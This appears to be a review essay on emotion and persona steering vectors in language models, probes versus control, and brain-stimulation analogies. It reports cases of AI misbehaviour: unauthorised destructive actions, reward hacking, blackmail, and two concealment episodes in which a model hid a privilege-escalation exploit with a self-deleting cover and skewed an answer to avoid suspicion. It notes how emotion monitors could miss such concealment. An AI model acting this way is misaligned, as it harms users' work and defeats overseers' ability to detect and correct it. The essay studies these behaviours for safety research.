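Suppose a model cheats whenever two numbers add up to more than 6. The first measures how few options it has left, and the second measures how unlikely anyone is to catch it. A "desperate" vector found from stories captures only the first number. Adding the vector makes the model cheat more, as the functional-emotions hypothesis predicts. If the first number is 5 and the second is 2, the model cheats and its desperation reading is high. If the values are swapped, it cheats just as readily, but the reading is low and a monitor raises no alarm. Peiris makes the same point about the 171 emotion vectors, noting that emotion probes cannot detect anything at a right angle to all of them.

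Peiris sorts the misbehaviour in Anthropic's report into three main kinds of episode, and notes which tools the company reports using on each.

| Kind of episode | Emotion vectors | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Reported | Reported |
| Repeated failure, sometimes followed by reward hacking | Reported | Not reported |
| Strategic concealment | Not reported | Reported |

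### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview

Destructive actions are hard-to-reverse steps the user has not authorised, such as deleting files without being asked, overwriting another developer's work, or changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done such things, cut each transcript off just before the destructive step, and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue from there with various vectors added.

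| Vectors added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Rigour, such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

The same pattern appeared without steering. In the steps before a destructive action, the model's activations had higher projections onto the positive-emotion vectors and lower projections onto the negative-emotion and rigour vectors than in similar sessions where it paused to reason.

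Adding "calm" to Sonnet 4.5 reduced blackmail and cheating, but adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" to Mythos Preview made it more likely to destroy someone's work. The experiments tested different models and different kinds of misbehaviour, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a calmer model isn't always safer.

Anthropic found these results somewhat unexpected and suggests a parallel with people, who tend to brood and feel less able to act when they are in a bad mood. Peiris objects that paranoia is an emotional state while perfectionism is a personality trait, and thinks a simpler explanation is that both put the model into a situation that calls for care. The experiment suggests that the vectors work largely by changing whether the model stops to think, but it cannot settle this dispute, because an emotion could cause that change as easily as a judgement about risk.

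*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds partial support for the idea of functional emotions in Sonnet 4.5, but objects that the vectors change the model's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation, as emotions do in living things. The Mythos Preview result complicates this objection, because the vectors there changed how much the model deliberated, which is at least somewhat more than changing its output.

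The episodes of repeated failure were observed without steering. In one, a user asked Mythos Preview to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. The projection onto "desperate" rose while the model made genuine attempts, fell when it settled for a trivial special case, and rose again when it doubted that even this would work. The projections onto "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented its final proof, which was wrong. In another episode, a broken tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get round the problem. The projection onto "frustrated" peaked early, "desperate" rose gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted its apology.

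Peiris argues that the desperation reading falls as soon as the model finds a way forward, legitimate or not, because the situation has changed. The record fits that explanation, but it also fits the emotional one, since people feel less desperate too once they see a way out. She finds satisfaction with a wrong proof hard to explain as an emotion, but people are also satisfied with wrong proofs they believe, and the model presented this one confidently.

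Peiris also misstates one of the steering results. Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" made it cheat more, but its writing showed no clear sign of desperation. She writes that the steering changed the tone of its output but not its behaviour, and offers this as evidence that steering towards calm might change only how a model sounds. Elsewhere in the same paper she describes the result correctly and argues that a real cause would have shown in the tone. That doesn't follow, because a state can affect a decision without affecting the wording.

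Her argument is strongest on concealment, which Anthropic describes in two episodes from early versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to run code with higher privileges by inserting it into a configuration file, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave an innocent reason for the deletion, but features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the time. In the other episode, a search that was accidentally too broad returned an answer the model had been told not to look up. The model submitted the answer and deliberately widened the stated margin of uncertainty to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active during the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared.

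Anthropic saw no such cover-ups in the final version. It reports no emotion readings for either episode, so Peiris is right about the gap. Emotion-based monitoring would miss a model that can hide a violation calmly.

### The test Peiris proposes

Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the concealment episodes. If the readings stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, emotion vectors cannot measure something important to safety. If the readings rise and fall with the features, the emotional account remains viable.

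In the permissions episode, the model built an exploit and then cleaned up in the same session, so the two phases can be compared. Anthropic had trained a version of the model to describe individual activations in words, though this method can invent details. The descriptions were full of excitement while the model was building the exploit, but included "cleanup to avoid detection" during the clean-up. Peiris expects emotion readings to persist through both phases if functional emotions drive the behaviour, and to go flat during the clean-up if the situation drives it.

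Two further checks would use the same tools. One would test whether any features related to reward hacking become active before the desperation reading rises in the episodes of repeated failure. The other would measure the angles between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. Anthropic did this for a feature representing unsafe and risky code. The feature's closest emotion vectors were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of only 0.13. Less than 2% of the feature's squared length therefore lies along any one of those vectors, though a combination of emotion vectors might account for more.

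Anthropic's steering experiments with the risky-code feature also supported the critics, because a developer could not have known from the feature's name whether to amplify or suppress it. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered it. Moderately amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, because the model now called the task unsafe and refused. In some other sessions, moderate amplification increased the misbehaviour and stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the forbidden act and its wrongness.

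Anthropic also tried to explain why some misbehaviour had become more common during post-training. The effect of steering with a given feature often changed during this training, which made it hard to trace the increase to any internal representation. In some cases the researchers had more success searching the training data, where they found examples of very similar behaviour being rewarded.

Flat emotion readings during concealment would be important because they would show that the proposed monitoring can miss concealment. But they would not show that a representation of the situation causes the concealment, since the concealment features are also only correlated with the behaviour. Peiris accepts that finding the right representation would take experiments that intervene on the model. Flat readings also would not refute Sofroniew and colleagues, who never claimed that emotions cause all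 misbehaviour.

Peiris objects that the functional-emotions hypothesis is hard to refute, because its supporters can name a different emotion for each kind of misbehaviour. Her own hypothesis has the same weakness, since someone who knows the outcome can nearly always describe a situation that fits it. A sharper test would separate emotions from situations in the stories, making some characters calm with no options left and others desperate with plenty. If a vector for "no options left" predicted and controlled cheating better than a vector for "desperate", she would have direct evidence for her view.

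### Whether steering recreates the model's own state

Peiris and Anthropic disagree about what a vector represents. A separate question is whether steering puts a model into a state that it would reach on its own and continue to compute from. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, began with a task that let them check this.

Researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a sequence of moves and write down the state of a small system after each one. The state includes a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves, so the model cannot work it out by counting them. After the model had written the bit, they edited its activation at that position to encode the opposite value, while the written text stayed the same.

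In a simplified version, the text shows 1, the edited activation encodes 0, and the next move flips the bit. The model will write 1 next if it computes from the edited activation and 0 if it relies on the text. The real model followed the edited value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. Comparable random edits had this effect about 2% of the time.

Shih and colleagues ran two checks to test whether the edit had changed the model's state or only inserted an answer. First, they kept the edit the same but changed the next move, and the model's output usually changed to match. Second, they copied in an activation from another run in which the bit had the desired value but the next result was different. The model mostly applied the current move to the copied value rather than repeating the other run's next result. A Mistral model followed the edited value even more often,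 93% and 94% of the time.

In one version of the task, editing a single direction in a space of 3,584 dimensions was enough for the full effect, and the model went on to compute from the new value. This is evidence against the view that editing activations can only nudge the output.

Shih and colleagues also tested the usual kind of steering, using function vectors, which researchers make by averaging the outputs of selected attention components over prompts that demonstrate a task. On the moves task, a function vector produced the desired next state in 64% of new cases, not far short of the direct edit. But only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that the direct edit had shown to hold the state. The vector therefore did not write the state directly, though later layers may have turned the rest of it into the right form.

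In the main comparison, a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translated English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten worked examples. In a shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the answers, so that "dog" might go with "gato", the Spanish for "cat". They tried to make the model perform the correct task despite the shuffled examples.

If steering recreates the model's natural state, copying in the activation that the correct prompt produces at the same layer should also work, and so should shrinking the steering vector to the size of the natural difference between the correct and shuffled prompts. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of copying in the natural activations at that layer and every later one.

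| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied in at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector shrunk to natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. So the vector worked by making a large change that never occurs when the model performs the task unaided, rather than by restoring the activation the model normally has at that point.

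The direction of the steering vector mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect or made the model worse at the task. In Qwen, three related vectors, including one made for another task, worked at least as well as the intended one, though a random vector was much weaker. Further tests suggested that steering pushed the models partly towards particular words. When the researchers swapped the labels that stood for the answers, the unsteered models switched to the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones.

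These results concern two language tasks, not character traits. Shih and colleagues chose the tasks and layers because steering worked well there, and they intervened only at the last position in the prompt. Copying in one activation may fail because later layers can still attend to the shuffled examples at earlier positions. A trait vector usually acts at many positions, so it might bring the model closer to a natural state.

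The figure of 77 does not carry over to the emotion experiments either. Sofroniew and colleagues changed the rate of blackmail with vectors only 5% as long as a typical activation. That percentage doesn't show whether the steering was gentle by the measure Shih and colleagues used, which compares the vector with the natural change rather than the whole activation. The equivalent test for "desperate" would be to measure how far the projection moves when the model turns to blackmail without steering, and then to steer by that amount.

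### What models report and what they do

If a trait such as boldness is a single setting inside a model, changing it should affect both how the model describes itself and how it acts. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

Two gambling games from psychology measured behaviour. In one, the player gains from each card turned over until a bad card brings a loss. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that earns more with each pump but may burst. Two questionnaires measured self-description, one covering general personality and the other covering risky activities directly. The same vector was applied at the same strength in the games and the questionnaires, so a different prompt could not explain any disagreement between them.

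The researchers found their vectors with nine methods, which fall into four groups. The table shows each group's typical effect relative to the spread of effects from random directions. The researchers counted an effect as real only if it was above 3.5 on this scale.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices in the games | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
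| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Kocielnik and colleagues tested vectors made from descriptions of character in 40 combinations of method, model and game. One of the methods followed Anthropic's recipe for persona vectors. The vectors changed what the models said about themselves but had no real effect on their behaviour in any combination. Raising the strength to eight times the standard level did not change this.

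Vectors from the models' own choices, by contrast, strongly changed behaviour but hardly affected self-description. Only 7% of the effect carried over from one game to the other, so they didn't capture a general willingness to take risks either.

Instructions seemed to be the exception, since they changed both. The researchers then removed 12 directions that represented possible shortcuts, such as the wording of the task, the format of the answer and a preference for larger numbers. This left only 32% of the effect on behaviour, too little to count as real. The vectors had mostly been making the models choose bigger numbers, which in these games means taking more risk.

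Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a vector for behaviour with a reversed vector for self-description to make models report more caution while taking more risks, or report more boldness while taking fewer. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. A developer who used a questionnaire to check whether steering had worked could therefore be misled.

The study covers one trait, in small models that make single decisions. Risk-taking may also be a poor trait to test, because people who take risks with money don't always take them with their health, and a general tendency explains only part of the variation. The emotion vectors in Sonnet 4.5 also came from descriptions, in the form of stories, yet they changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. So vectors from descriptions can sometimes change behaviour, but the study shows that researchers have to measure the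 behaviour itself to know whether a vector has changed it.

### How well the optimists' replies hold up

Supporters of steering can answer that emotion vectors respond to meaning, not just to wording, as the Tylenol test showed. In another test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user says their marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes plans for an anniversary party. The sentence about the party is identical in both versions, but the "happy" projection just before the model's reply is much higher when the marriage is going well.

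Evidence from models that handle images supports the same conclusion. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that vectors found from text changed how models interpreted emotions in pictures, much as vectors found from images did. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. In one set of pictures, steering changed the emotion a model identified in 47% of them, but changed the gender it identified in only 2%.

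This reply rebuts the claims that emotion vectors are just lists of emotional words and that any large push would have the same effect. It does not answer Peiris's objection, because a dangerous dose changes both the situation and the emotion that fits it. In one version of the Tylenol test the user feels great, and Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the rise in "terrified" to the model's assessment of the situation.

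Supporters can also point out that the vectors predict behaviour even without steering, as they did with Sonnet 4.5's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each, and the versions that led to the most blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings before the model began reasoning. In Mythos Preview, the activity that preceded destructive actions matched the effects of steering.

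This is a good answer to anyone who would extend the Shih results to emotions. If the vectors worked only as an unnatural push, there would be little reason for natural activity along them to predict the same behaviour. But a common cause, such as a representation of the situation, could still raise both the desperation reading and the rate of blackmail. Ruling that out would require holding the desperation reading at its ordinary level while increasing the pressure on the model, and checking whether blackmail still becomes more common. Nadaf's work on emergent misalignment comes closest to this, because removing a few directions throughout training prevented the bad behaviour.

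The evidence on preferences is also limited, because it covers only the model's stated preferences between activities. Eleos AI Research, an outside group whose findings appear in Anthropic's report, tested Mythos Preview on harmless tasks and found that its stated preferences only weakly predicted which ones it chose. Peiris adds that emotion readings for the tasks Mythos Preview preferred were more consistently related to the emotion's intensity than to its pleasantness. That suggests engagement with a task more than enjoyment of it.

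The most practical reply is that a proxy can be useful even if it is not the cause. A barometer helps forecast storms without causing them. This reply works for monitoring as long as the proxy and the behaviour correlate in the situations that matter. Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and fix badly framed training tasks, where a false alarm or a missed case does limited harm.

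The case for relying on a proxy is much weaker for control than for monitoring. Changing a proxy need not change its cause, just as moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather. A vector that does change behaviour may also change it in the wrong direction elsewhere, as "peaceful" and "relaxed" did in Mythos Preview. Even for monitoring, a developer needs to know where the proxy fails. For emotion vectors, the obvious places to check are the two known cases of concealment, but Anthropic has published no emotion readings for them.

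## The case for using trait directions to measure models, not to control them

Some researchers accept much of the critics' evidence but would still use trait directions to measure models. Zeng and colleagues make the fullest case for this. They think persona vectors are more useful for understanding how a model's behaviour is organised than for controlling it, and they would compare the vectors to a map instead of the usual slider.

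A researcher can use a trait direction to measure a model either by reading the model's activations along that direction, as a probe does, or by steering along it and recording how much the model's behaviour changes. Zeng's group took the second approach and mapped which traits change under steering and which do not.

### An audit of 53 traits

The audit covers two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Of its 53 traits, 17 describe how a therapist might behave, 8 a primary-school teacher, and 9 an AI agent carrying out tasks. The other 19 are generic, such as sarcasm and optimism. The researchers wrote 40 questions for each trait. The models answered each question without steering and then with the trait's vector added, at strengths of up to 2.5 times the raw vector. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait.

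A trait's gain is the rise in its score between no steering and full strength, averaged over the layers where the researchers tried the vector. They sorted the traits into three categories:

- A natural trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points.
- A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10.
- An intractable trait starts below 70 and gains no more than 10, or the model won't produce the examples needed to find a direction.

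| Domain | Traits | Natural in Qwen3-8B | Natural in gpt-oss-20b | Mean gain, Qwen3-8B | Mean gain, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3.78 | 2.42 |
| Teaching | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8.09 | 3.66 |
| Clinician | 17 | 6 | 6 | 18.39 | 11.56 |
| Generic | 19 | 3 | 7 | 21.36 | 11.30 |

Steering hardly changed any of the nine agentic traits, including resourcefulness, autonomy and ethical conduct, which the models showed by default. It had the largest effect on exaggerated or unwelcome behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, steering raised hyperbole by 42 points, impoliteness by 41 and hallucination by 39. In gpt-oss-20b, it raised hyperbole by 46 points and sycophancy by 33.

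A board-certified psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable. Six of those, including empathy and owning up to mistakes, were natural in both models. The exception was an exploratory style of questioning, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural. Zeng and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the behaviour developers want the default, and that steering mostly brings out departures from it.

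One test steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of generic traits, with both traits at full strength. A pair counted as destructive if both traits scored more than 20 points below the best score each reached alone.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Both traits stayed strong | One trait suppressed the other | Both traits weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
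| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Steering towards two traits at once can weaken both, as happened with anger and evil. Pairs that weakened each other had the most similar vectors on average, with a cosine similarity of 0.24. This may be because adding two similar vectors is much like doubling the strength of one, which can push a model too far.

Natural traits, by contrast, persisted, and the worst outcome in a mixed pair was that the steerable trait disappeared. This suggests that default traits are hard to remove. But Qwen3-8B had only three natural traits in the generic group, so all 51 pairs that include one depend on those three. The researchers also added the natural trait's own vector each time, which may have helped it persist.

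### Whether the defaults had room to rise

A trait that starts at 92 out of 100 can gain at most 8 points, so it counts as natural however strong its vector is. Averaging the gain over layers can make even more traits count as natural. Suppose a trait rises from 70 to 100 when the researchers steer at layer 20, but doesn't move at the four other layers they try. Its average gain is 30 divided by 5, or 6 points, so it also counts as natural. The finding that steering hardly moves defaults could therefore be partly a ceiling effect.

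The agentic questions probably raised the starting scores. In one question that tests for resourcefulness, a deadline is close, a colleague has given up because the instructions are ambiguous, and the model has to say how it would proceed, so almost any helpful answer is resourceful.

Zeng and colleagues found that the unsteered score alone reproduces 92.5% of the labels in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b, and they recommend it as a low-compute way to screen traits. This result also means that the vectors contributed little to the map. For instance, the match with the psychologist's judgement mostly reflects how the models answer without steering, and a researcher could have found it with a list of questions and a judge.

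A ceiling on scores can't explain why some of gpt-oss-20b's default traits fell when the researchers tried to increase them. Emotional containment (staying steady when a patient is distressed) fell by 15 points and empathy by 8. Full-strength steering may have damaged the answers generally, but the audit didn't include a comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would have helped to show whether it did.

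Steering downward would be the best test of whether an autonomy vector controls the trait. A vector that can't raise a score from 90 might still lower it to 30, and would then control the trait. Zeng's group tried only positive steering strengths and lists the lack of a systematic test of negative ones among the study's limitations.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) tested steering in both directions, though on preferences instead of character traits. The researchers asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to choose between pairs of tasks, and trained a probe to predict its preferences from its activations. They then steered along the probe's direction while the model read one of the two tasks. When both tasks were harmless, steering negatively on one was enough to control the choice, but steering positively had little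 effect. The researchers suspected that the model's preference for most harmless tasks was already about as strong as it could be.

Another experiment supports the explanation that the direction looked like a weak control only because the default assistant already rated harmless tasks highly. The researchers told the model to play an evil character who despises helpful work, so harmless tasks started with a lower rating and had more room to rise. Pushing a harmless task up along the same direction then made the model choose it more than 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for the default assistant.

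Steering can also raise agentic traits that start low. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, gave a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model 50 tasks and a set of simulated tools. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were requests for help from the user. Adding an autonomy vector cut these requests from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls, such as running code and searching the web, from 0.30 to 2.10. Counting tool calls doesn't show whether the model used its added independence well, and at higher steering strengths it stopped calling tools. But Yap recorded what the model did, whereas Zeng mostly asked models what they would do, so this result makes it hard to argue that steering can't change agentic traits.

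The audit's scores may also be biased, because the judge, gpt-oss-20b, was one of the two models being tested. Zeng and colleagues compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on answers from a third model and got similar curves. But that check covered only evil, hallucination and sycophancy, which developers try to suppress. It doesn't rule out that gpt-oss-20b overrates its own good behaviour, so the agentic results for Qwen3-8B are more reliable.

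The audit still provides a description of two models' default behaviour and good evidence that upward steering brings out exaggeration and flattery more easily than it strengthens conduct that is already good. It doesn't show that the defaults resist control.

### Personality directions in a larger model

The argument for using trait directions to measure models rests on different evidence. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) looked for directions that match the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits in psychology: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness.

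The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and briefly explain each answer. This gave each character five trait scores and a written self-description. They then put each description in a prompt, asked the model ten everyday questions and recorded its activations. For each trait and layer, they used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the characters' scores. Unlike a simple comparison of two groups, regression uses the whole range of scores.

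The directions worked well as probes. When the researchers instead described a personality with single adjectives, projections onto the directions cleanly separated adjectives at the high end of each trait from those at the low end. The separation was clearest in the middle and late layers.

Steering was less consistent. In one test, the model picked the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half of them extraverted ("I am the life of the party") and half introverted ("I have little to say"). As the steering strength changed, its choices moved in steps from one extreme to the other. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. Steering also made little difference to open-ended answers, such as an account of a difficult decision.

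Even within this study, the best directions for reading and steering differed. Frising and Balcells calculated directions from several positions in the text. Directions from the last word position of the prompt separated the adjectives but didn't steer reliably. The directions that steered best were averaged over the whole prompt.

The failures may also be due to how the experiments were run. The researchers added their vectors only at the last position of the prompt, so the effect may have faded over a longer reply. Anthropic, by contrast, added persona vectors while the model was writing its answer. The researchers also read through the open-ended answers without scoring them, and some of the questions, such as "What are the primary colors?", leave little room for personality.

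Later work has had more success. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports steady control over individual personality traits, using vectors adjusted to interfere with each other less. In Mistral-7B, its method raised extraversion and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness. So although the Big Five study shows that a direction can measure a trait well and still control it poorly, it doesn't show that personality can't be controlled.

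### Why a direction can be good for reading and poor for pushing

A direction can measure a trait well without being able to control it, just as a thermometer reads a room's temperature but does not set it. A direction can also control a trait but measure it poorly. Turning up a heating dial warms a room, but the dial's position is a poor guide to the temperature if a window is open.

The same thing can happen inside a model. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, and only the second affects how much the model flatters its user. In flattering responses, the first number is 10 higher on average and the second is 2 higher. The first number makes an excellent probe, but changing it doesn't affect flattery. The usual subtraction gives the vector (10, 2), which increases flattery inefficiently. Raising the second number by 4 requires adding the vector twice, which also raises the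 first number by 20. This could be one reason steering often takes the unnaturally large changes that Shih and colleagues measured.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 2-2B, a small model that often makes up answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From the fifth layer on, a probe could tell invented places and facts from real ones without error. Adding the difference between the two groups' mean activations should have made the model more cautious, but the model made up answers more often.

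The direction that did make the model decline to answer was poor at detecting invented items. Given one invented and one real item, it ranked them correctly only about 70% of the time. As a compromise, the researchers took a direction that detects invented items and turned it 15 degrees towards the one that produces refusals. With this added, the model declined 60% of questions about subtly invented facts, up from 13%, and wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real items.

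A direction that predicts a behavior can sometimes control it too. In the same model, a single direction both predicted whether an answer in JSON, a data format, would come wrapped in extra formatting marks and removed those marks every time when added. Researchers can't identify such cases by measuring the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one. The directions for detecting invented items and for refusing lie about 83 degrees apart, but Galeone and colleagues point out that a separately built detector for the formatting is also almost at a right angle to the direction that controls it.

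The gap also appears in a much larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. Gilg and colleagues trained their preference probe on both Qwen and Gemma. At the layers they compared, the probe predicted preferences slightly better in Qwen, with a correlation of 0.946 against 0.874. Steering along the probe's direction changed the probability of choosing a task by 0.94 in Gemma, almost the full range, but by only 0.06 in Qwen, where much stronger steering barely increased the effect. The Qwen test was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. The researchers note that Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may weaken steering along a single direction. Yap's model has the same kind of design and responded strongly, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

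Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small push into three parts:

effect ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much a push along the direction changes the model's output. Responsiveness is how much the concept can change in the current context. Alignment is how well the change in output favours words that express the concept. Because the three multiply, a low value for any one of them can spoil the effect. In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it, so that pushing towards a concept suppressed it.

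In these models, the later layers are sensitive to only a small part of the activation, equivalent to between 23 and 47 directions out of several thousand. Ordinary probes also use the rest, because it contains information that helps with prediction. Confining the probes to the sensitive part improved typical steering scores by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, and reduced the probes' accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

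Responsiveness describes the ceiling effect mathematically. If the words that express a concept have a total probability of q, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% but only 0.22 when q is 95%. With the other two parts equal, a small push has less than half as much effect on a concept the model already expresses strongly, at 95%, as on one at 50%. The formula applies in both directions, so lowering a strong default may also take a fairly large push.

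Alignment helps explain why context matters so much. The direction that best promoted a given concept varied between passages, and in most of the models the best directions for two passages had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A fixed vector can therefore work for one prompt but not another, as happened in the Big Five study. However, the theory measures concepts by the probability of particular words, while a character trait often consists of how a model behaves over a whole conversation.

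### What makes a reading trustworthy

A direction used to measure a model should reveal something that the text alone does not. Persona vectors did this when they predicted the effects of training data that a filter had passed as harmless. Gilg and colleagues tested for it directly by comparing a probe on Gemma's activations with a probe on a separate model that only encodes the text of a conversation. Both probes rated harmless tasks above harmful ones for the default assistant. When Gemma played an evil character, the probe on its activations rated harmful tasks higher, in line with the character's preferences, but the text-based probe did not.

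Researchers can still use steering to check their probes. *Don't Ask* (2026), which examines what models' numerical reports about themselves measure, steered along each probe's direction only to confirm that the probe read the intended state. A probe's readings can still be useful when this check fails. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence on a medical question and the effect of steering on that question, but used the readings to help choose which questions a model should decline to answer.

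The hardest test for using trait directions to measure models is whether a reading keeps its meaning after training changes the model, which is the change developers most want to measure. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature passed this test, because it picked out misaligned versions of GPT-4o after many kinds of bad training. The preference probe failed it when Gilg's group trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist and applied the probe they had fitted to the original model. Its readings had almost no correlation with the new model's preferences (−0.10). A probe fitted to the sadistic model reached 0.71, but the researchers first had to work out that model's preferences from its choices.

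## How trait directions compare with brain regions

People who study trait directions often borrow language from neuroscientists, who have long had to work out what a reading of brain activity means and whether changing that activity changes behaviour. Anthropic calls persona vectors "loosely analogous to parts of the brain that 'light up'" when a person's mood or attitude changes. It also says that steering a model made it less intelligent, "unsurprisingly, given we're tampering with its brain". Zou and colleagues drew on cognitive neuroscience when they set out representation engineering. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, by Stanford's Luo Lab, a neuroscience group, concludes from experiments that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" can be useful for language models.

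Brain experiments give good reason to think that stimulation can change behaviour, but much less reason to think that a trait has its own location in the brain or that activity somewhere in the brain is enough to identify it. Taken literally, the comparison between trait directions and brain regions still suggests that a trait has a location in the model, that activity there shows the trait at work, and that a developer can treat the trait there as a doctor treats a patient.

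### What stimulation can change

Steering has a close precedent in research on vision. In a part of the visual cortex called MT, clusters of neurons fire more for motion in one direction, their preferred direction, than for motion in the opposite direction. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes an experiment on these clusters that Salzman and colleagues published in 1990. Rhesus monkeys watched moving dots and reported their overall direction with an eye movement to earn a drink. When the researchers passed a small current through one of the clusters, the monkeys chose its preferred direction more often.

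The researchers had found each cluster's preferred direction by recording from it, so they could predict which way the current would shift a monkey's judgement. A trait direction provides the same kind of evidence if it can be used both to read a model and to steer it. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) also report that damage to MT made monkeys worse at the task, and that its neurons were sensitive enough to motion to account for how well the monkeys performed. Researchers seldom check whether the projection onto a trait direction is sensitive enough to account for a model's behaviour, but this matters for control. If the "desperate" projection predicts blackmail only loosely, something else also affects whether the model blackmails someone, and limiting desperation may not affect that other cause.

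The experiment also shows that stimulation can change an animal's choice without changing what it wants. The monkeys presumably still wanted the drink and tried to earn it by answering correctly, but the current changed their evidence about the dots. The "blissful" vector may have changed Sonnet 4.5's choices between activities in the same way.

Stimulation elsewhere in the brain can affect motivation. In *The will to persevere induced by electrical stimulation*, Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013) passed a current through the anterior midcingulate cortex, towards the front of the brain, in two patients with severe epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes in both patients to find the source of their seizures. The current made both patients expect a challenge and feel determined to overcome it. One patient, whom Yong (2013) quotes in *Electric Brain Stimulation Triggers Eye-of-the-Tiger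 Effect*, compared it to riding into a storm and feeling that he had to "push harder, push harder, push harder". Neither patient felt this in sham trials, when the team delivered no current, and the effect disappeared when the team stimulated a point 5 millimetres away.

This evidence consists of only two people's reports of what they felt, not measurements of how long they kept at a difficult task. The difference between self-report and behavior also matters in models, because Kocielnik and colleagues could change a model's description of its own boldness without changing how boldly it acted.

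Animal studies provide better evidence about behaviour. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats that can press a lever to stimulate their own medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres involved in reward. They run uphill over hurdles and endure electric shocks to reach the lever, and some press it for 24 hours or more until they collapse from exhaustion. They keep choosing the lever when reaching it becomes harder or more painful, as they should if the choice is based on a value. But the stimulation gives them a new goal that overrides their ordinary ones, rather than making them care slightly more about one of those.

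Strong steering can have a similar effect on a language model. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released "Golden Gate Claude", a model in which it had greatly increased the activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought every conversation back to the bridge, as a neuroscientist recalls in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). A developer who wants a model to give honesty more weight in hard cases doesn't want it to talk only about honesty, so a powerful effect alone doesn't make a vector useful.

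Brain treatments are a more practical reason for caution, because they can have side effects and can help for reasons nobody understands. Deep brain stimulation, which doctors use to treat illnesses such as Parkinson's disease, can alter a patient's mood or personality. Surgeons began treating psychiatric disorders with cingulotomy in 1948 and later used it for chronic pain. The operation damages the cingulum, a bundle of nerve fibres, or the cortex around it. *The cingulum*, a review of such treatments, reports improvements in depression and anxiety but no settled explanation. One suggestion is that patients become more easily distracted and so fixate less on their pain.

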